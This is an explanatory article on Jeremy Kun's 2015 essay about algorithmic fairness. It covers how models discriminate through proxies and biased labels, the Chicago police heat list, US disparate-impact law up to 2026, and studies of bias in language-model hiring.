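# Jeremy Kun's 2015 post "What does it mean for an algorithm to be fair?"

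## What did Kun's post say, and how was it received?

"What does it mean for an algorithm to be fair?" is a short essay that the mathematician Jeremy Kun published on his blog, Math ∩ Programming, on 13 July 2015. Kun argued that a program that learns from past data can discriminate against a racial minority even if nobody intends it and the program isn't given anyone's race. He thought the main obstacle to a remedy was the lack of a good definition of fairness. The essay contains no theorems or experiments. Kun meant it as the first of a series for readers who program or do mathematics.

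When Kun wrote the post in 2015, he was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at the University of Illinois at Chicago. He has since become a staff software engineer at Google, where he works on tools for computing with encrypted data.

### The White House report and the bank

The essay starts from a government report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014). In January 2014 President Obama had given his counselor John Podesta 90 days to lead a study of "big data", the mass collection and analysis of information about people, and the report was the result. In its covering letter, Podesta and four colleagues called it "a significant finding" that such analysis could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment and elsewhere. A summary released the same day, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014), adds that big data might put some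 groups at a disadvantage "inadvertently or intentionally". It also recommends that the federal government build up the technical expertise to spot practices with a discriminatory impact.

Kun summarized this as a one-line warning that algorithms can facilitate illegal discrimination, and he called that warning central. That emphasis was Kun's rather than the working group's, since only one of the group's six recommendations concerned discrimination. The other five were about privacy and data protection.

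Kun's first example, which he calls "not-so-imaginary", is a bank that advertises high-interest loans online. When someone visits a website, an algorithm uses the little information it has about the visitor to pick the ad they are most likely to click.

Kun assumed his readers knew the vocabulary for such systems, which the bank example can illustrate. The bank's system uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes by a rule learned from past examples. Here a case is one visitor paired with one advertisement, and the classes are "will click" and "will not click". A feature is a piece of information about the case that the classifier receives as input, such as the visitor's rough location or the page they came from. The past examples, here a log of earlier visits, make up the training data. Each example has a label, the recorded outcome that the classifier learns to predict, which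 here is whether the person clicked. A protected group is a set of people whom lawmakers or designers want to shield from discrimination, which in Kun's example is black users.

Kun wrote that poor and uneducated people, who often belong to racial minorities, have historically been more likely than others to fall for predatory loan advertisements, and that a system that maximises clicks will pick this up from the log. An example with invented numbers shows how a small difference in click rates can completely separate two groups. Suppose that among visitors from poor districts, 5 in 100 clicked on a high-interest loan and 2 in 100 on an ordinary one, while among everybody else the figures were 1 and 2. If the system shows each visitor the advertisement their group clicked on more often, every visitor from the poor districts sees the high-interest loan, including the 95 in 100 who would have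 ignored it, and no other visitor does.

This can happen without anyone at the bank thinking about race. The system's objective doesn't penalize it either, because the label records whether someone clicked, not whether the loan helped the borrower. Kun stated without qualification that such behavior is illegal, which seems slightly at odds with his complaint a few paragraphs later that American law offers no precise test of discrimination.

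Kun's next example involves a search suggestion rather than a loan or any other decision about a person. He reported that Google's search box completed the words "Are transgenders" with "going to hell?". He granted that this might be the most common question of its kind and that most people might not mind seeing it, but he thought it still showed that programs which learn from human behavior reproduce the prejudices of the majority. "Majority" seems too strong. Autocomplete is roughly a tally of past searches, as Kun explained later that summer, and the most frequent ending of a phrase can come from a small fraction of the people who typed its beginning. The example does show that a program can repeat a slur that no engineer at Google wrote into it.

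### The heat list and the missing definition

Kun's sharpest criticism concerned a case in his own city, Chicago, where the police had been using an algorithm to compile a "heat list" of potential repeat offenders. Miles Wernick, the engineering professor who worked with them on it, denied that it used "any racial, neighborhood, or other such information". Kun called this ignorant. He wrote that a program can still learn race from the remaining data after race is removed, and that where race correlates with crime, a program that does so is doing exactly what its designer built it to do. He thought bias could enter through the designer, who may explore the data in a biased way and carry the result into the program, or through the data, which may already contain the biases of the people whose decisions produced it.

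Wernick's denial concerned the algorithm's inputs, but others had asked about its output. The attorney Hanni Fakhoury, whose questions appear in Techdirt's *Chicago PD Believes It Can See The Future, Starts Warning Citizens*, wanted to know how many people of color were on the list. Kun went further and put the burden of proof on the people who build such systems. He wrote that Wernick should "prove mathematically" that the policing algorithm does not discriminate.

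He then partly retracted this demand, calling it "a bit naive" because there was no accepted definition of a fair algorithm, and so nothing definite for Wernick to prove. The law did not supply one either. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effect, without proof of intent, but Kun complained that courts decide case by case and that a mathematician "can't make progress with that". Until this point in the essay he had scolded practitioners for not knowing something that researchers know, but from here on he described difficulties that researchers face too.

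Kun then blames everyone involved. He writes that practitioners often understand statistics poorly, managers do not understand algorithms, experts in discrimination law have no training in auditing software, and engineers have no training in law or social science. He adds that companies such as Google and Facebook employ their own mathematicians and adopt new methods faster than outsiders can follow.

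Perhaps worst of all, even the best researchers could not interpret many of the models they built. Kun's main example was deep learning, the technique behind most image tagging. A deep neural network combines pixel values into simple patterns, then combines those into more complicated ones. Kun asked whether anyone could look at the patterns and tell if they encoded "discriminatory information". He cited the recent scandal in which Google's software had tagged pictures of black people as apes. The cause might have been the data, the learning algorithm or some obscure adjustment, and he doubted that even the designer could tell which. He claimed, without giving a source, that only about ten people in the world understood the practical side of deep learning well enough to get record results. He also considered older methods such as support vector machines and boosting highly opaque.

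Kun considered defining fairness the main obstacle, rather than the opacity of algorithms. He thought that changing existing algorithms to make them fair would be hard, but that computer scientists were suited to the challenge once they knew what fairness meant. He could have added that opacity matters more under some definitions than others. Someone who defines fairness by outcomes can count the decisions for each group without looking inside the model, but a definition based on the reasons for a model's decisions would require finding those reasons.

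The essay ends more hopefully, saying that researchers were starting to work on the problem. Two days before the post, Kun had spoken at the Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning about changes to a learning method, AdaBoost, that seemed to make it fairer. Podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), a Slovenian blog notice, lists the workshop in Lille on 11 July, as part of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Kun probably chose deliberately to open with the White House review, since the organizers' announcement of the first workshop, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, had also started from it.

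Kun promised that his next post would cover the research he liked, the tension between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals, and ideas for keeping a controversial system, such as a policing algorithm, accountable. He planned further posts to explain why a useful definition of fairness is so hard to find and to describe his own work with coauthors. The fairness tag on Kun's blog lists one later post, from October 2015.

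### The version for general readers

On 13 August, a month after the essay, Kun (2015) made the case again in a new article, *Big data algorithms can discriminate, and it's not clear what to do*. It appeared on The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers.

Kun later replaced the bank example with that of Brett Goldstein, a former Chicago policeman who in 2010 had deployed a program that directs officers to places where the police have made arrests before. Goldstein maintained that the program "had absolutely nothing to do with race" and consisted of equations. In July Kun had attributed the claim that equations can't be racist to unnamed "experts", but now he cited a named official who had said nearly the same thing.

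Kun also described a cause of unfairness that does not depend on prejudiced data, which he took from the Google researcher Moritz Hardt. If a small minority behaves differently from everyone else, a program that minimises its total errors may do so by misjudging the minority. Kun gave the example of an algorithm with 85% accuracy that is wrong about every black user. This could happen if thirteen of a hundred users were black and the algorithm misjudged all thirteen and two others.

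Kun had become more cautious about the law by August. In the July essay he described the bank's behavior as illegal, but in August he wrote that the law is unclear at best on how it applies to algorithms, and "at worst, it's a mess". He still considered the lack of a definition of fairness "maybe an even deeper problem".

Kun's practical request also changed. In July he had wanted practitioners to prove that their systems were fair. Now he asked businesses to share their data with researchers, which he thought would bring the most progress for the least work. He wrote that companies were afraid of looking racist or of losing a good algorithm to a competitor, and that the Chicago police had refused to release the heat list even under a freedom of information request. A panel of experts at the Lille workshop had struggled to name any easy gains. Sharing data is a more modest demand than proof,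 and firms could start on it at once. But Kun wanted the data for benchmarks to compare supposedly fair algorithms, and those benchmarks would still need the missing definition of fairness.

Other outlets quickly republished or excerpted the article. Phys.org kept the original headline, while Social Science Space changed it to *Beware! Big Data Is Not Free of Discrimination* (2015). The World Economic Forum ran the same text as *Do big data algorithms discriminate?*, with a closing note that publication does not imply endorsement. The Living Library published an excerpt as *Big data algorithms can discriminate, and it's not clear what to do*, and Machine Learning Times published one as *Big Data Algorithms can Discriminate*. The Conversation lets others republish its articles free of charge, so this list is better evidence of the article's reach than of agreement with it.

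### What readers said

There is less evidence of how readers received the July essay itself. TagTeam, a Harvard link-sharing service, lists it among the bookmarks of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, with no comment attached. Kun moved the blog off WordPress in 2024, and the essay's page now has no comments. No archived comments have been found, nor have any threads about it on Hacker News or Reddit.

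Readers did argue about the same idea elsewhere that summer. In mid-August the security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) pointed readers of his blog to a New York Times interview with Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research. In it, Dwork explained that a university that trains a program on its old admissions decisions will repeat its old discrimination. The commenters were responding to Dwork and did not mention Kun. They were a handful of self-selected readers, so their comments illustrate how some people reacted to the argument but cannot show how common any reaction was.

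Some readers were not persuaded. One, named JD, thought that advertisements need not be fair, and compared Google's to those of a Houston attorney who advertises on a hip-hop station to reach black customers. JD was disputing whether targeting is wrong, and Kun had assumed that his readers agreed with him about that. Peter Pearson accepted that biased data produce biased results and proposed requiring both the algorithm and the data to be unbiased. That would require a definition of unbiased data, which raises the same problem Kun had posed.

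On the first morning, a reader called "edge" proposed what Wernick had offered as a defense. Edge's "simple 2-second answer" was to remove the variables to which the algorithm should be blind, since it cannot judge on inputs it does not have. In parentheses in the next sentence, edge acknowledged that a zip code may correlate with wealth or race. Mike Barno replied that in the United States the correlation is strong, and that marketers had built a system for classifying households on zip codes. A Mora warned that removing variables can backfire in complicated systems, because judging a person's performance sometimes requires context. For example, a program that doesn't account for the Chinese New Year will underrate a salesman in China whose figures dip during the holiday.

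Ray Dillinger remembered a program from student days that was supposed to make purely rational business decisions. Given the information that women in general faced pay discrimination, it cut the salaries of all its female "employees", on the grounds that they would get no better offer elsewhere. That program's data identified which employees were women, but Nate pointed out that a dishonest designer would not need to include such a variable. A credit bureau that wanted a racially biased rating could probably build one from innocent-looking criteria in the data it already collects, then deny that race was involved.

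## How can a model discriminate when race is not among its inputs?

Kun replied to Wernick that a program can learn race from the data that remain after race is deleted. This is correct but explains only part of the problem. Inferring race improves a model's predictions only if race helps to predict the labels, so where the labels come from matters as much as which inputs the model uses. A model can also work badly for a minority without inferring anyone's race.

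### Proxies and redundant encoding

A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about membership of a protected group, such as a postcode in a segregated city. A deleted attribute is redundantly encoded if a program can still infer it from the remaining features. Kun described this in July without naming it. The term "redundant encoding" goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues. Its appendix, "Catalog of Evils", includes the practice of replacing an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to neighborhoods whose residents are poor or people of color, is an old example. Dwork and colleagues thought that months or years of online activity might well reveal which group a person belongs to, too. Deleting the "sex" and "interested in" entries from a Facebook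 profile almost surely doesn't hide that a man is gay, since an informal study had predicted this from the preferences of his male friends. They added that such an encoding can do harm even if nobody knows about it.

A single clue to a person's race usually reveals little, but many clues together can reveal much more. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a program has a set of yes-or-no facts about each person, each true of 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Guessing a person's group from one fact is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 25 such facts is right about 85% of the time, and over 101 facts about 98%, if the facts are independent. Real facts about people overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly. How far it rises in practice is an open question. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, a study of the health records of more than 7.7 million patients, notes that theorists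 often say models become nearly certain of race as features accumulate, but that there is little empirical evidence for this.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter for Stanford's MS&E 125, simulates 5,000 borrowers in two groups with repayment rates of 49.9% and 60.4%. A model given each borrower's group, underlying ability to repay and a proxy predicts repayment rates 10.5 percentage points apart. A model given only the proxy predicts rates 14.7 points apart, but it lacks the ability score as well as the group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the group. A linear approximation suggests that deleting only the group would reduce the gap to about 4 points. That would remove more than half of the gap but not all of it, as one would expect when the model keeps an imperfect proxy.

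### Labels that record past prejudice

Information about race does harm only when it is useful for prediction, and prejudiced labels can make it useful. Barocas and Selbst (2014) warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that algorithms can "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers" through their data.

Groups A and B have 500 people each, and 60% of each group is creditworthy. In the past, loan officers approved every creditworthy member of A, only half of the creditworthy members of B, and nobody else. The labels therefore mark 60% of A and 30% of B as approved. 80% of B and 20% of A live in East district, and the rest live in West.

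| District | Members of A | Members of B | Past approvals | Truly creditworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 100 | 400 | 180 (36%) | 300 (60%) |
| West | 400 | 100 | 270 (54%) | 300 (60%) |

The bank now trains a model on these decisions, with the applicant's district as the only input, and approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50%. The model approves everybody in West and nobody in East, so it approves 80% of A and 20% of B. This increases the advantage of A over B from two to one under the officers to four to one, because the threshold turns a moderate difference between the districts into a total one. The model also rejects the 60 creditworthy members of A who live in East, whom the officers had treated well.

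The bank's own tests would not reveal the problem, because the bank has records of its officers' decisions but not of applicants' true creditworthiness. The model matches 59% of those past decisions, compared with the 55% it would match by rejecting everyone. But when its predictions are compared with true creditworthiness, the model is correct for only half of the applicants, while approving everyone would be correct for 60%.

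If the labels had been accurate, both districts would have the same rate, 60%. The district would then not help predict the label, the model would approve everyone, and the gap between the groups would disappear, even though the district would still indicate a person's group as well as before.

### When a model ignores a proxy

The blogger Chris Stucchio (2016) used this last point to object to Cathy O'Neil, who blogs as mathbabe, and other writers who had made much the same argument as Kun. He argued that a model that minimizes its errors will use a proxy only if the proxy improves its predictions, and that the model may even correct for bias in its inputs.

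To support this, Stucchio simulated 1,000 students, about a quarter of them black, and predicted their college grades by linear regression. This method gives each input a coefficient, which is how much the prediction changes when that input rises by one unit, and chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The inputs were scores on an admission test and a school exit exam. Some versions also included the student's race or three proxies for it.

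| Simulated world | Admission test | Exit exam | Race or proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race has no effect | 0.367 | 0.329 | race: 0.011 |
| Black students score lower and earn correspondingly lower grades | 0.369 | 0.292 | race: 0.030 |
| Tests understate black students' ability | 0.345 | 0.335 | race: 0.318 |
| Tests understate it, race deleted | 0.299 | 0.309 | none |
| Race has no effect, race deleted, proxies kept | 0.337 | 0.324 | proxies: 0.044, −0.016, −0.024 |
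| Tests understate ability, race deleted, proxies kept | 0.325 | 0.306 | proxies: 0.144, 0.082, 0.116 |

The coefficient on race stayed close to zero where race had no effect on grades beyond the test scores. In the second world, the model still predicted lower grades for black students, by about 0.33 points on average, but they did get lower grades in that world. In the third world, both tests scored black students half a point too low. This would lower their predicted grades by about 0.34 points, but the coefficient on race offsets nearly all of that, a correction that is lost if race is deleted from the inputs.

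The proxies behaved the same way. When race was irrelevant, they had almost no influence, even when Stucchio used 28 of them, enough to identify most black students easily. When the tests were biased, the proxies took on positive coefficients, which partly corrected for the bias. Redundant encoding helped black students in that case, and removing every proxy would have harmed them.

A model that can infer race will not necessarily use it. Kun's argument also requires that race correlate with what the program predicts.

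Stucchio's simulations, however, assume that the college grades contain random noise but no prejudice. In another run, Stucchio left the tests unchanged and added 0.33 points to black students' grades, and the coefficient on race was 0.325. Stucchio concluded that a regression cannot distinguish biased tests from a real difference between groups. It can't detect bias in the outcome either. If professors marked black students 0.33 points too low, the same regression would give race a coefficient of about −0.33, and its predictions would reproduce the professors' prejudice. The same thing happens in the example of the two districts when the labels are the officers' approvals.

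Arrests have the same weakness as a measure of crime. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas describes how predictions can distort them. A program sends more police to an area, the police find more of the crime that happens there, and the new arrests seem to justify sending even more police. People there are then more likely to be caught for the same offense, and the recorded crime rates diverge from the true ones.

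Sorelle Friedler raised a related worry, that an all-white company that trains a model on its own employees will stay all white. Stucchio replied that errors from limited data can favor either group, and that the company could fix them with an experiment in which it hires enough black people to measure how they perform. That seems right for chance errors, but heavier policing of one group skews the arrest figures in one direction, and more data of the same kind would not correct this. The experiment is a better idea than Stucchio's brief mention of it suggests, because a bank can learn whether the applicants it normally rejects would repay only by lending to some of them.

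### Rules that suit the majority

Kun took the idea of sample size disparity from Hardt's *How big data is unfair* (2014), which argues that even perfectly honest labels would not guarantee fairness. Classifiers generally improve with more examples, and there are always fewer examples of a minority. Predictions about minorities therefore tend to be worse, unless what a classifier learns from the majority also holds for them.

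A pattern that holds for the majority often doesn't hold for a minority, so a model can discriminate even when race is not an input. Hardt gave the example of a social network that tries to tell real user names from fake ones. Among white Americans a real name is usually a common one, but in some ethnic groups names are far more diverse. In an extreme case, suppose that all the rare names are fake and all the common names real in a majority of 900 users, and that the reverse is true in a minority of 100. A classifier that can apply only one rule to everyone will treat rare names as fake, so it will be right about 90% of users and wrong about the entire minority.

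Here the harm comes from leaving out group membership, since a classifier that received it could apply a different rule to each group. But Hardt pointed out that doing so means acting on a protected attribute, which people may find objectionable in itself, and that minorities overlap and have no clear boundaries. It also poses a computational difficulty, because efficient methods exist for learning one linear rule, but Hardt knew of none for learning an arbitrary combination of two.

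Kun's figure of 85% accuracy with every black user misjudged requires a reversal of this kind. If the only problem were too few examples, the classifier's guesses about black users would approach chance and still be right about half the time. Hardt gave a milder example, in which an overall error rate of 5% might conceal a 50% error rate on ethnic names and none on the others. Collecting more examples from the minority helps when there are too few, but if the pattern is reversed, ten times as many users in the same proportions would leave the single rule for names unchanged.

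### What the heat list used

Kun's main example was the Chicago police's heat list, officially the Strategic Subject List. Later documents showing the list's inputs support Kun's complaint about Wernick's defense, but they don't establish that the list discriminated.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version for the RAND Corporation, a research organization. That version estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from only two inputs: the number of people arrested with that person who later became homicide victims, and the number of such victims one link further away in the network of joint arrests. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list, after adjusting the selection by hand, and 77% of them were African-American. Of the 17,754 arrestees who had at least one such link to a victim, 77.5% were African-American.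 The list therefore had about the same share of African-Americans as the pool it was drawn from, but that pool included only people who had been arrested.

In August 2016 the Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) went further than Wernick had. It denied that any version had used race, gender or ethnicity, or any information that might indirectly reveal them, such as a person's neighborhood or "which gang he or she is a member of". Version 5 was then in use, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) gives its eight inputs:

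- age at the latest arrest
- incidents as a shooting victim
- incidents as a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- violent incidents as an arrestee
- arrests for unauthorized use of a weapon
- narcotics arrests
- gang affiliation
- the trend in the person's involvement in crime

The denial may be literally true about gang membership, since recording whether someone belongs to a gang differs from recording which gang. But the claim that nothing in the data could indirectly reveal race is hard to believe. Chicago magazine pointed out that black and white people use drugs at similar rates, but police arrest black people for drug offenses far more often.

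The most suspect inputs seem to have had the least effect. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) estimated the weight of each input from data the city had released without names. Age had the largest effect, with scores falling about 40 points on a 500-point scale for every ten years, followed by having been a victim of a shooting or assault. Gang affiliation had barely any effect, and Version 6 dropped it along with narcotics arrests.

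The released data were incomplete, though. Wernick told South Side Weekly, a Chicago newspaper, that after computing each person's score, the program adjusted it for the scores of people arrested with them. The newspaper had asked about a black teenager with four drug arrests who had the maximum score of 500, although he had never been shot or arrested for violence. Wernick explained that a relatively high number of the people arrested with the teenager had been involved in shootings. People probably tend to be arrested with friends and neighbors, so this adjustment could restore some of the neighborhood information that the inputs left out.

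The argument about prejudiced labels fits the heat list less well than predictive policing in general. The later versions of the list predicted whether a person would be the victim or the offender in a shooting, and the record of who gets shot depends much less on police choices than the record of who gets arrested for drugs. These versions used arrests mainly as inputs. If arrest records overstated the danger from black residents, Stucchio's third simulation suggests that leaving race out may have prevented the model from correcting for that bias.

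Wernick also told South Side Weekly that he had tested the scores for racial bias, and that people with the same risk got the same score regardless of race. This was much closer to what Kun had demanded than the original denial was. But the public could not check the test, and Karen Sheley of the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois complained of "a lot of 'trust me' going on". Saunders and colleagues did not assess the model's validity, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General did not include racial bias among the six general concerns it listed.

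Saunders and colleagues assessed the effect of being on the list. People on it were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people who were not, and the list contained only 3 of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year. But people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This figure is based on nine arrests, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The police's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects when a shooting happened. If so, the list was helping to produce arrests. Later versions used arrests to compute the scores.

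By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The program scored everyone whom the police had arrested within four years, even for a minor offense, but left out gunshot victims with no arrest record. According to Chicago magazine, 56% of the city's black men in their twenties had a score. Because most scores were low, this figure reflects how many of these men the police had arrested rather than how many the model rated dangerous. The Chicago Office of Inspector General judged the scores unreliable, partly because the police had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, and criticized the model for treating every arrest as proof of guilt. The police shut the program down on 1 November 2019.

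### Language models and indirect cues

The models that Kun wrote about have to learn a proxy for race from the data for a particular task. A large language model has already learned associations between words and groups of people from its training text, and may be able to guess someone's background from a single résumé.

*Beyond the Name* (2026) tested this on nine openly available models, using résumés without identifying details. It kept applicants' stated languages constant so that they could not reveal the ethnic group, and varied the strength of the other cultural cues. Overall, the models named the intended ethnic group 75.7% of the time. Every model was always right with the strongest cues, but accuracy with the faintest ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models, a difference that an audit using only obvious cues would have missed.

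Some attributes are easier than others to infer from the remaining data. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) used a statistical model to look for words in anonymized German résumés that revealed the applicant's gender or ethnicity. Even after gendered wording was removed, gender was easy to infer from words such as "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (goal-oriented), but ethnicity was hard to infer. Language models wrote these résumés, so the clues may reflect the models' stereotypes more than the habits of real applicants.

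A model can infer a person's group without discriminating against them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also measured models' decisions, having 18 models compare anonymized résumés directly, or score them and draw up a shortlist. The models could infer ethnicity from language cues and gender from hobbies. They systematically favored résumés with cues associated with Chinese and white men over those with cues associated with Malay and Indian women. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the disparities, and increased them in some models. These résumés were also machine-written, so the results show a weakness in the models but don't measure how much discrimination happens in real hiring.

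Stucchio's argument is less reassuring for general-purpose language models. It concerned models fitted to the outcome they predict, but a language model can judge applicants without ever having been fitted to a record of how well people did the job, so its reaction to a cue need not reflect anything about performance. The direction of the bias is also hard to guess. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covered 29 models and 177 occupations, and found that the models favored female and black candidates and penalized disabled ones.

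## Why did Kun say that fairness needs a formal definition?

Kun argued roughly that the people who deploy a model should have to prove it is fair, which requires a precise definition of fairness, and that US law doesn't contain one. Computer scientists have defined other vague ideas exactly, such as security and privacy, so he thought they might be able to do the same for fairness. Kun admitted that his demand for proof was "idealistic", but he treated the difficulty of meeting it as a reason to look for a definition.

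### The burden of proof

Wernick's poor defense of the heat list is not evidence that the list was unfair. A better reason to put the burden on the deployer is that only the deployer has the evidence, as Kun's August complaint about withheld data implies. This supports a duty to test a model and disclose the results, which is weaker than a duty to prove the model fair.

American employment law already divides the burden of proof between worker and employer. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by employers. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes how a disparate-impact case proceeds. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and "consistent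 with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact. In 1989 the Supreme Court required the worker to disprove the employer's justification, but Congress reversed that in 1991.

Kun would have the employer show that its model is fair, even when nobody has any evidence against it. That could be a very heavy burden, because Kun wanted a definition that would work for "any subgroup", and the Office of Legal Counsel remarks that virtually every employment practice disadvantages some protected group at least slightly.

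Judges have found discrimination without a formal definition of fairness, though Kun is right that a mathematical proof needs a precise statement to prove. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that established disparate impact, a power company required applicants to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without using a numerical threshold, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

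A programmer needs a definition more than a judge does. A judge can look at a finished practice and decide that it is unfair, but a learning algorithm minimizes or maximizes a number, so the programmer has to express fairness numerically. Even with a definition, a theorem would cover only part of what Kun asked of Wernick. One can prove that a training method keeps the gap between two groups' approval rates below 5 percentage points in the training data, but whether the gap stays that small next year depends on who applies, which is a statistical question.

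### The 80% rule and business necessity

The 80% rule was never meant to define a disproportionate effect. In his complaint about the law, Kun wrote that the rule does so "precisely", and then that it is "somehow not enforced as stated".

It comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted together. To apply it, one divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 50% of the applicants from one group and 30% from another, the ratio is 30/50, or 60%, which fails. A rate of 40% for the second group would have passed. Some invented cases show why this can't settle whether a practice discriminates:

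| Hired from group A | Hired from group B | Ratio | 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 60% | fails |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% | fails |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 82% | passes |
| 960 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 83% | passes |

The employer with ten applicants from each group may have failed by chance, since one more hire from group B would have meant a pass. The employer with 20,000 applicants passes, although chance could not plausibly explain a 9-point gap among so many people. In the last case, members of group B are five times as likely to be rejected, but the rule compares only success rates. The guidelines partly address these problems by letting agencies act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and disregard a larger one that rests on small numbers. The ratio is a rule of thumb for deciding which practices to examine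 more closely.

According to The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?*, the rule also assumes that groups are alike in the qualities that ought to matter, so any large difference in outcomes must come from faulty measurement or unfair treatment. Someone who rejects that assumption for a particular job will not accept the ratio as a measure of fairness.

Kun also said that cases usually depend on whether an individual was treated unfairly, which is wrong at least for disparate impact. An individual may bring a disparate impact suit, but has to show an effect on a group. Kun's description fits claims of intentional discrimination better.

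His criticism of the business-necessity defense is stronger. In his August article, Kun reported Barocas and Selbst's view that a hiring algorithm could be "blatantly racist" and still lawful if it were "even mildly successful at predicting job performance". Machine learning makes this a real difficulty, because an employer can justify a selection test under the guidelines by showing with data that its scores predict important parts of the work, and a model trained to predict job performance is designed to do that. Kun left out that the worker can still win by proposing a better alternative. This option may help workers more against an algorithm than against a human recruiter, because an expert can train a second model and compare the two.

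Kun was right that Title VII leaves its central terms open, because the statute does not say when a practice is job-related or a business necessity. The guidelines are far less vague. They require an employer who relies on a test's power to predict performance to document 34 "essential" items, including the averages and spread of the scores.

### US law in late 2026

The federal government has since turned against disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 rejected the doctrine insofar as it creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ (as quoted by the Justice Department). On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the commission's guidelines were unconstitutional. The office mainly argued that employers who are liable for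 unequal results will hire by race to avoid lawsuits. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

On their reading, an employer shows business necessity if a practice is merely "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. In 2015, Kun presented such a weak standard as a defect of the law. The Justice Department now considers that standard a constitutional requirement.

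The opinion also matters for any attempt to build a definition of fairness into a model. The lawyers cite the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII's ban on intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. An engineer who adjusts a hiring model until two racial groups have similar success rates may face the same legal risk.

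Other agencies have made similar changes. In July the Education Department stopped treating unintentional harm to one group of students as discrimination, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August, Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes the health department's new rule.

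Kun's first example is about lending, and fair lending protections are now in dispute in the courts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed or narrowed three protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the bureau over the changes on 29 October.

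The 80% rule may soon disappear from federal regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October it had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

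Evidence may become scarcer as well. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending a requirement, dating from 1966, that companies with at least 100 employees report the number of their workers each year by sex, race and job category. Nobody can calculate hiring rates from these reports because they don't cover rejected applicants, but they can show where to look more closely.

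But Congress has not changed Title VII. Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts that will hear those suits. Plaintiffs can also still bring claims under state law. The law firm Jackson Lewis says states are expanding their requirements, with pay reporting in California and Illinois, a Massachusetts law on workforce demographics, and emerging rules for AI-assisted hiring. An employer could therefore lose a private suit over a model that federal agencies would not have challenged.

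These reversals show why Kun wanted a definition that did not depend on "the court majority", but a formula would not have prevented them. Two lawyers can agree that a ratio is 60% and still disagree about whether an unintended difference of that size is wrong.

### The example of privacy

Recent successes in "connecting security, trust, and privacy" gave Kun hope that fairness could be formally defined. He didn't name any, but differential privacy is a likely candidate, and Dwork, one of its inventors, had gone on to study fairness. An analysis is differentially private if changing any one person's data changes the probability of any result by no more than a fixed factor.

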